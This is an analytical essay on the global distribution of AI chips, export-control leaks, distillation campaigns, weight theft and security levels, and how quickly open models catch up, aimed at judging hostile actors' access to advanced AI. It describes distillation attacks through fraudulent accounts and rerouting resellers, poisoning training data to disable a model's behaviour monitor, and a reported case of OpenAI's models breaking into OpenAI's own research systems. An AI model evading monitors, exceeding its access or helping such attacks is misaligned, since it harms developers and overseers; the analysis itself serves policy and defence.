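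The companies that develop leading models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had available at the end of 2025. Its median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. The five medians add up to 6.1 million, about 30% of the world's total. The other 70% includes chips used to select advertisements and chips that almost anyone can rent.

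About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and counts the chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 individual systems. In March 2025 the United States had 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Companies' share of that performance had risen from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80%, so a government that wants to use the biggest machines now usually has to go to a company. The list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. One extra system could noticeably change the shares, but it is reassuring that both methods give the United States about three-quarters.

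China's share is less certain. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up another 3% of the world's compute and would bring China close to the 10% in the customs data. None of these figures includes computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns a significant minority of chips to "Other" owners, without a full breakdown. A hostile group with a few hundred chips would be in that category, if the data included it at all.

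The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000, a ninth of Colossus 2's capacity.

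Figures for the end of 2025 are already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

### The companies that make the chips

Control over manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that attaches high-bandwidth memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats TSMC's wafers, its packaging and this memory as the three critical parts of the supply chain.

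Huawei's difficulties show how hard it is to do without these suppliers. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. If one of China's largest companies can't build a rival supply chain within a few years, a terrorist group could not make its own chips and would have to buy, rent or steal them.

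### Export controls and their leaks

The United States has used its position in the supply chain to limit China's access to chips. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China, and it refused most licences by default. China's share of the world's AI compute has since fallen, though American companies' huge spending would have reduced it anyway. Chips now reach China through licensed sales and smuggling, and Chinese companies can also rent them abroad.

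In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), total shipments to China can't exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to American users, and licence holders must identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

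The effect depends on how many chips exporters ship. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But the Institute for Progress counted only 250,000 H200s made for China at the time of its analysis, and Nvidia had reportedly moved some production to newer chips for American customers. Both kinds of chip need the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep sales to China well below the legal maximum.

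Smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount smuggled in two ways. One starts from court cases and news reports about chips that left the legal supply chain and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell. Together they give a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators hear about 10% of the smuggling or 80%.

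In the largest case on Epoch's list, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The smallest case involves a college student who brought in six chips. Controls catch some of the trade, as Fortune (2026) reports, but the list of cases keeps growing. Trade statistics also suggest that a lot gets through. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

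Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow if the customer passes checks on sanctions and intended use. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the lower end, renting matters about as much as smuggling, while at the upper end, Chinese companies would be using several times more compute abroad than they own at home.

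Chinese companies may also have been buying Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that such sales have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary is (Quartz, 2026). That guidance concerns purchases, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips from a foreign owner. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22. In July, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) listed resale through companies outside China and the lack of a permanent legal basis for the controls among the remaining gaps.

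These controls slow down a country that wants millions of chips. They were never likely to stop someone who wants eight.

### Training a model and running one copy

A hostile actor might want enough hardware to train a leading model, to run one copy of a finished model, or to run enough copies to do serious harm. These amounts differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

Training is the hardest part to hide and to pay for. Beam's developers used about 10,500 processors at their peak. Epoch's smuggling estimate equals about 466,000 chips, enough for 44 clusters of that size, although most of the chips are less powerful than Beam's and are spread among many buyers. Smuggling on this scale can help a state or a large company train models, but a small group would have trouble buying even one cluster. At $35,000 per chip, roughly the per-chip cost of Colossus 1 in March 2025, 10,500 chips would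 cost $370 million. Renting processors for only Beam's two main training stages, about 10.3 million processor-hours, would cost $31 million at an assumed $3 an hour. These sums will fall as training gets cheaper, but for now most terrorist groups can't afford them.

Running a finished model is mainly a question of memory. GLM-5.2, the open model that alarmed Saxe, has 744 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up

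744 × 10⁹ parameters × 1 byte = 744 gigabytes.

The model's weights take up 744 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least ten H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or six H200s, with 141 each. The model also needs memory for intermediate results while it runs, and longer texts require more. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 384 for intermediate results, so Saxe's eight-processor machine is a realistic size.

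Users can also store each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 372 gigabytes and fit on five H100s or three H200s. If the student's six smuggled chips had 80 gigabytes each, they could have held GLM-5.2 in this form.

A machine with eight chips costs about $280,000 at Colossus's price per chip. Grey-market dealers in China charge more. One deal in Epoch's list was for about 2,000 chips at $103 million, or roughly $50,000 each. At that price, eight chips would cost about $400,000. Renting eight for $3 an hour each costs $576 a day, which many individuals could afford for a week or two.

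An eight-chip machine is also easy to hide. At Colossus 1's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would need 12 kilowatts, about as much as ten American households. The computers at the Horinger data centre use 170 megawatts, so Epoch can estimate its capacity from satellite images and the cooling equipment on the site. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. He is right about a machine that runs one copy, but the biggest training sites are easier to see than most weapons factories.

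### A hundred copies against a hundred thousand

One copy of a model may be enough to help a person with a toxin. Other plans, such as attacking thousands of companies at once, would need many. To compare what a hostile group and a leading developer could run, suppose that:

- both use GLM-5.2 or a model of the same size, on machines with eight processors each;
- the group rents 800 processors at $3 an hour, which costs about $1.75 million a month;
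- the developer has OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025, and each H100-equivalent counts as one processor;
- the developer uses half of this to run models and half for research and training, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025;
- each machine counts as one copy. In practice one machine can work on many tasks at the same time, but this is true for both sides.

| Hardware | Processors | Copies |
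|---|---|---|
| One machine | 8 | 1 |
| The group's rented cluster | 800 | 100 |
| 1% of the developer's capacity for running models | about 8,700 | about 1,090 |
| All of that capacity | about 872,000 | about 109,000 |

The developer could run about 1,100 times as many copies as the group. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute implies between 78,000 and 137,000 copies for the developer, so uncertainty about that compute hardly affects the comparison. Using a bigger model would change the number of copies more. If the developer's model needed four times as much hardware per copy, the developer could run only about 27,000 copies. If the group used Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 processors per copy, its 800 processors could run at most 12 copies instead of 100.

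H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit here because they measure arithmetic, and running a model depends on memory and the links between chips too. Epoch found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer fleets can therefore run more copies than the table suggests.

It matters more how many of the developer's copies would be working on defence. OpenAI serves around a billion users, most of whom want help with other things. The group's 100 copies equal less than 0.1% of the developer's capacity for running models. If the developer used only that share for defence, the two sides would have equal capacity.

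### When greater numbers protect people

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If the same holds for defence, honest users with far more compute should be able to overwhelm a hostile AGI, at least while their models are about as good as the hostile one. Saxe makes a version of this argument for software.

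A compute advantage helps most when both sides compete in volume. A criminal who sends ten times as many fraudulent messages will probably reach about ten times as many victims, but an email provider with enough compute can check every message. A hundred copies of a malicious AGI also couldn't match a leading company's research programme or run an economy large enough to supply an army. Kyle Chan, in the same Brookings collection, fears that hundreds or thousands of agents could search for security flaws in parallel and overwhelm a network. But if such an attack is dangerous because of the number of agents, the side with more chips has the advantage.

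The argument is much weaker when the attacker needs only one success. Suppose that attackers run *a* copies and defenders run *d*, that all of them search the same software for flaws, and that every copy is equally good at it. The chance that the defenders find any particular flaw first is *d* ÷ (*a* + *d*). If there are *n* flaws and the searches are independent, the chance that the attackers find at least one of them first is

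1 − (*d* ÷ (*a* + *d*))ⁿ

The table gives this chance for 100 attacking copies.

| Number of flaws | 1,090 defending copies | 109,000 defending copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 99% | 4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 60% |

With 11 times as many copies as the attackers, the defenders find about 92% of the flaws first, but the attackers almost certainly find at least one of the 50 first. Even if the defenders have 1,100 times as many copies, the attackers probably find at least one first when there are 1,000 flaws. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, so the number in the last row isn't absurd.

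The model leaves out things that help each side. It assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it, which is far too generous to them. But an attacker often needs to exploit several flaws in succession to reach anything important, and breaking into one computer isn't a catastrophe. A head start for defenders would also reduce *n*, the number of flaws, which can help more than many extra copies later. Under these assumptions, defenders with 1,090 copies who reduced the number of flaws from 50 to one would cut the attackers' chance from 99% to 8%.

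More compute helps the defenders even less against a biological weapon. If one copy can guide somebody through making a pathogen, the defenders' 109,000 copies don't reduce the number of attempts, and any vaccine they designed would still need trials and factories.

### How harm grows with the number of copies

Much of this disagreement would disappear if researchers knew how much more harm a hundred copies can do than one. A simple way to express the possibilities is

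harm = *c* × *n*ᵏ

where *n* is the number of copies, *c* is the harm that one copy can do, and *k* describes how harm grows. If *k* is 1, as it might be for fraud, cutting an attacker from 100 copies to 10 prevents 90% of the harm. If *k* is 2, because the copies achieve much more by working together, it prevents 99%. If *k* is only 0.1, because the first copy supplies nearly all the dangerous knowledge, it prevents about 21%. Limits on compute are therefore a good defence against some kinds of harm and a poor one against others, even if the limits work equally well in every case.

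Researchers could estimate *k* for hacking by giving groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same isolated test network and measuring how far each group gets. They would have to measure damage as well as count successful break-ins, since a thousand agents may break into the same weak computer a thousand times. For biology, an uplift trial could compare people given one copy of a model with people given a team of copies. If the second group did hardly better, restricting the number of copies would offer little protection.

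A cloud provider may also not notice a hostile customer. The group's 800 processors are about 0.004% of the world's AI compute, and a small company might rent as many for ordinary work. A provider can see who pays, how much hardware the customer uses and how much traffic leaves the data centre, but it may not know what the model is generating. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute without a scheme that makes providers identify their customers. Such a scheme would make renting harder for known criminals, but it would be less effective against a front company like the one in the Supermicro case and would have no effect on somebody who owns the machine.

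Providers are probably much more likely to detect an attack that needs many copies than one machine answering a chemist's questions, because the attack involves a large order and may send suspicious traffic to thousands of targets. They could test their detection by letting authorised teams rent clusters of different sizes under false names and attack networks built for the purpose. If they stopped most of the 800-processor clusters within a day or two, a hostile group would have trouble using its hundred copies for long, though it could still run a single copy on its own machine.

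## How methods and weights reach other actors

A hostile group that can run an AGI on its own machine still has to get one. Training one from scratch would mean repeating the leader's research, including its failures, so followers usually read papers, hire experienced people, train on a stronger model's answers, or obtain the finished weights instead.

The formula for catching up also shows how much time such a shortcut saves. If it makes the follower's project *s* times cheaper, the wait falls by

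ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*g*)

years, where *g* is again the factor by which the cost falls each year. Someone who obtains the weights skips the training altogether and doesn't have to wait for costs to fall.

### What a published method saves

A paper mainly saves its readers from failed experiments. If a developer tries 20 ideas, each using a tenth as much compute as the final training run, and only one works, the whole project uses three times as much compute as the final run. A rival who reads which idea worked needs to test only that one, and so uses 1.1 times as much compute as the final run. This saves the rival about 11 months if *g* is 3 and five months if *g* is 10, which is Ho's best guess.

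Since GPT-2, leading developers have mostly stopped providing this help, though they still publish tests of what their models can do. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

Open developers disclose much more. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gives the design, the processor-hours used, and the methods for training with less precise arithmetic. Its 2025 paper on R1 explains how to teach a model to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, and describes some approaches that failed. DeepSeek did not publish the training data for either model, so anyone trying to reproduce them still has to collect data and find chips and engineers.

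### When publishing research helps attackers

OpenAI's decision to hold back the largest version of GPT-2 started a long argument about whether withholding models makes anyone safer. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that an attacker could do the same. Many critics of the delay cited the practice in computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

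Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison with software flaws is misleading. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because attackers would probably have found it anyway, a patch removes it completely, and automatic updates can deliver the patch to everyone. Other kinds of knowledge lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publication favours attackers even more in the case of nuclear weapons, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

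Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research often resembles the locks more than the software. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Programs that detect AI-generated material help, but attackers can use the same programs to select material that escapes detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so a paper that makes misuse worse might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

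The people who gain most from a publication are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone": capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it for themselves. A simple way to express this is

gain = chance of being able to use it × (1 − chance of discovering it anyway)

An actor's gain from a published method can be measured as the chance that it could use the method multiplied by the chance that it wouldn't have discovered it anyway. With invented figures, a state laboratory that could certainly use the method but had an 80% chance of discovering it gains 0.2. A criminal group with a 60% chance of using it and a 10% chance of discovering it gains 0.54, and an amateur with chances of 5% and zero gains 0.05. Which actors gain most depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps strong laboratories. Code helps weaker ones, because strong ones could write it themselves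 after reading the paper. Weights help people who can't afford the training, so they are the most useful item for a small hostile group.

The paper's examples come from 2020, when the main worry was fake text and speech. A model that finds software flaws is closer to the computer-security case, since its findings lead to patches that protect systems if operators install them. Research that helps someone make a pathogen is closer to the lock case.

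### What people take with them

Even if laboratories stop publishing their methods, those methods can still spread when staff change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. A researcher who leaves can't lawfully take files, but will remember which experiments failed. That knowledge can be as useful to the new employer as a paper the old one never published. Terrorists would benefit less from this route because they would have trouble recruiting such researchers.

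Merely knowing that something is possible also helps. A research director who gives an approach a 10% chance of success might assign two people to it, then 200 once a competitor has shown that it works. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well on many tests. But DeepSeek may have started before September, and the American government accuses it of having copied from American models at the time, so nobody can tell how much of its speed came from knowing that such a model could exist.

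### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy skills from a stronger model without access to its source code or weights, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. The developer sends the stronger model, the teacher, a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, to make each successive word of those answers more probable. The teacher's developer may have used millions of processor-hours of reinforcement learning to find good ways of solving problems, but the student can learn from the solutions without repeating that search. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or generate practice tasks for it.

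Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to an answer Claude had already given, which produces material for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

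Later allegations were much larger. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, made between May and July 2026. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies: the four already mentioned, StepFun and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They said some operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not claim that it had directed them.

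China called the accusations unfounded. Moonshot denies that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation and attributes them to a new design. But some evidence doesn't depend on the American companies. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. The practice also extends beyond China. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* mentions a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

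### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges indicates the companies' effort rather than how much they gained. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected 26 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion, over 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it could supply a large part of the much smaller, more carefully chosen data that developers use afterwards. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the 26 billion tokens would cost only $390,000.

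Beam's training gives a rough upper limit to the saving. Its developers used about 3.2 million processor-hours for pretraining and 7.1 million for reinforcement learning. If a follower could replace all the reinforcement learning with a teacher's answers, it would cut its training compute by a factor of 3.2. That would save about a year if *g* is 3 and six months if *g* is 10. If distillation replaced only half the reinforcement learning, the saving would be about five months or two months, respectively. Actual savings are probably closer to the lower figures, because a student that has only imitated answers may still need practice on tasks where it makes its own mistakes.

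People who know the industry disagree about how important distillation is. The American agencies called it "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' work, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Anthropic made the weaker claim that these companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped them earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent progress. His doubts deserve some weight because his employer is one of the companies complaining.

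The best evidence so far comes from American companies' efforts to make distillation harder. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that month, and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. The same article suggests that a chip shortage could cause a longer delay, as Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computers abroad.

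In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of Brookings sensibly explains that blocking distillation mostly affects the later stages of training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships, whereas limits on rented compute affect the large pretraining runs that new flagships need.

This also affects estimates of how fast costs fall. Scher's faster rates include distilled models, so they may overstate the progress of a follower who has lost access to a teacher model. Similarly, the American agencies point out that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost leaves out the cost of any data the company obtained by distillation.

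Outsiders can't distill an AGI that its developer keeps entirely in-house, but they can start the day customers get access to it. Safety training gives only partial protection, and the student model needn't learn to refuse anything. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens won't teach a student about them, but it will teach programming and the use of software tools, which are also useful for hacking.

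### What governments and developers did about it

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused foreign companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. When American officials complained to Chinese regulators in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

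Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, but by mid-October the government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass a bill against distillation. Existing law may not help much. Some legal specialists doubt that a model's answers count as intellectual property, and a company that sued for breach of its terms of service would have trouble proving who was behind a chain of foreign resellers.

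Developers have had to rely mainly on technical measures. They look for thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts and share what they find. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that could expose the model's reasoning. The American agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would also get worse answers without knowing it. None of these measures stops a company from buying logs of ordinary customers' conversations with a model.

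Lawfare expects the government's measures to help somewhat but considers chip controls the stronger tool. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for some foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, closing part of a gap in its export controls. The requirement also helps against distillation, since a company still needs chips to train the student model.

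### Stealing the finished model

A malicious actor who steals an AGI's weights gets its full ability at once, without needing the training data, the method or the training cluster. Finding hardware to run a single copy may take only days. The interval between the first AGI and the first malicious AGI can therefore end almost immediately after a theft, even if training one would have taken the actor many years.

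The files are small enough to send over an ordinary business connection. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. At one gigabit per second, copying it takes

(2.8 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 22,400 seconds,

or about six hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same theft takes 259 days, which gives guards a much better chance of noticing it. The limit is practical only if those computers don't have to serve millions of customers directly.

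In 2024 the research institute RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, based on which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack whatever target is easiest |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

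These levels have shaped companies' own policies, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Under a typical policy, a company that finds its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon must have security strong enough to keep out hackers who don't work for a state. A model that can automate AI research requires protection against states. If the company can't provide the required security, it is supposed to stop increasing the model's abilities until it can. Painter describes an exception under which a developer that believes other people's models have already made the risk intolerable could carry on, but would have to notify the authorities. The spread of dangerous models could therefore weaken the commitments meant to slow that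 spread.

Companies say less about the security level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard intended to stop most thieves, roughly comparable to SL3, but its policy excluded state-sponsored programmes aimed specifically at the company. Hendrycks and colleagues ask the whole industry for about the same level of protection.

SL5 would take years because some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, such as the hardware RAND recommends to let people use a model without being able to copy it. Developers would also need to trust all their software, much of which depends on free components that hobbyists maintain. They could write replacements, but new software with few users tends to contain more undiscovered flaws. Staff would have to wait for permission to run experiments and would lose easy access to the newest models. This would slow safety research too, because much of it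 consists of testing those models. Painter recalls hearing that a company of 30 people might have to move its whole staff to security. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what was necessary. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

Publicly known cases include weights that leaked after a developer shared them with selected outsiders, and employees accused of taking confidential files. In September 2026 Google reported that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code. These cases are poor evidence of how often theft succeeds, because a developer may never notice that someone has copied a file, or may choose not to disclose it. The model itself is now a possible insider threat. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also broke into parts of OpenAI's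 own research systems.

State agencies are the most likely to succeed in stealing a well-secured AGI, but a state that steals one has reasons to keep it from terrorists and from its enemies. The interval would continue unless that state used the AGI to harm people or guarded it badly. Imperfect security is therefore still useful if it limits the number of thieves.

An attacker could also do harm without stealing the weights, by corrupting training data. This could give an AGI harmful aims or disable the program that monitors it for harmful behaviour. Training requires large amounts of outside data, so a developer cannot restrict incoming files as tightly as outgoing ones. SL5 protection against theft would do little to stop such an attack.

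### Release and who decides on it

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as having them stolen, except that everyone can get them, not only the thief. A developer can delete its own files and ask hosting sites to do the same, but people who have downloaded the model can keep, copy and share it. A licence that forbids harmful use deters only those who fear being sued. Anyone with modest resources can remove an open model's safeguards.

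The decision to release a model's weights also covers abilities that the developer hasn't seen. Users may later connect the model to new tools, or train it further on specialised data, and make it more dangerous than it was in the developer's tests. By then the developer can only warn people.

In practice, the company that trained a model decides whether to release its weights. The United States has restricted government purchases of Chinese open-weight models and encouraged American alternatives, but by October it had not banned the Chinese models, as Zhou notes. Even a ban would not remove copies in other countries.

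Because one release is enough, the most permissive developer decides for everybody. Suppose that five companies have equally dangerous models, and each company has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its model safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This problem arises even if every company means well. Nick Bostrom and two co-authors named it the unilateralist's curse.

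Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a company's restraint is pointless because somebody else will publish soon. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good rule for a professional body or a government, which can influence the whole field, but it achieves much less for a single company whose competitors ignore it.

### How much time each channel removes

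This comparison of the channels assumes a follower with $10 million who wants to match a project that cost $1 billion in total. If *g* is 10, a follower without help waits 24 months. The figures for publication and distillation come from the illustrations above.

| Channel | Time removed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Nearly all 24 months, for anyone with the hardware | Firm, since developers regularly publish weights |
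| Theft of weights | Nearly all 24 months, for the thief | Firm on the effect, weak on how often it happens |
| Distillation | At most about 6 months | Good evidence that it is common, but its effect is disputed |
| Published methods | About 5 months | Firm that they help, weak on how much |
| Staff moves | Up to about 5 months, for one employer | Mostly anecdotal |
| Knowing that a result is possible | Unknown | A few suggestive cases |

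A follower who distilled a stronger model and read its developer's papers would save about 11 months but still have to wait 13. Guarding weights therefore protects the interval much more than guarding papers does, at least against someone with little money.

Abilities gained through one channel can also spread through another. A terrorist group is unlikely to run a distillation campaign with thousands of accounts, but Alibaba or Z.AI can use what it learns from Claude in a model it then publishes. If distillation saves the company two months, everyone else gets the same ability two months sooner. This is a better reason for defenders to care about distillation than anything a small group could do with it directly.

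Published methods would rank first in the table if Byrnes is right that a gaming computer can train an AGI. Anyone who read the method could then produce the weights at home, perhaps within weeks, so protecting the original weights file would achieve very little.

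## How long open models have taken to catch up

A small hostile group that can't train or steal a leading model can wait until a company publishes an equivalent. Several organisations' estimates of how long this takes range from three to ten months, and most of those from 2026 fall between four and seven.

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored as high as a given open model, then count the time between their release dates. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, calculates that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. This method can measure only past lags, and open developers may need more or less time to match today's best closed model than they needed for o1-preview.

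### General ability

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* notes that the index uses item response theory, which puts models and tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues used such a scale to measure algorithmic progress.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. The gap was about seven points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the gap had averaged four months, or eight points, since January. Increases of one month and one point are small for rounded averages, so they are weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

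The lag in months also depends on how fast closed models improve:

lag = gap in points ÷ points that the best closed models gain per month

Epoch's latest figures imply a gain of about two points a month. If closed models began to gain four points a month and open models stayed eight points behind, the lag would fall from about four months to two, although the difference in ability would be the same. A short lag is therefore weaker evidence of open developers' strength than it first appears, because it may only mean that everyone is improving quickly.

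Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes it look closer to the leading models than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the gap between open models and the leading ones is almost twice as long on private tests. A four-month gap on public tests could therefore mean nearly eight months on private ones.

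Some of the difference may come from the method. Private testers sometimes run open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. The first model to pass a given score has also often done so partly by chance. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky score, and the measured lag comes out too long. Private tests don't always favour closed models. In *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security tester reports that the open GLM-5.1 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws, though the test covered only flaws that this one tester had already discovered.

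### Hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lagged the frontier at hacking by 6 to 10 months from January to September 2025. By July 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to between 4 and 7 months, depending on the kind of test.

The estimate of four months comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how it functions without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

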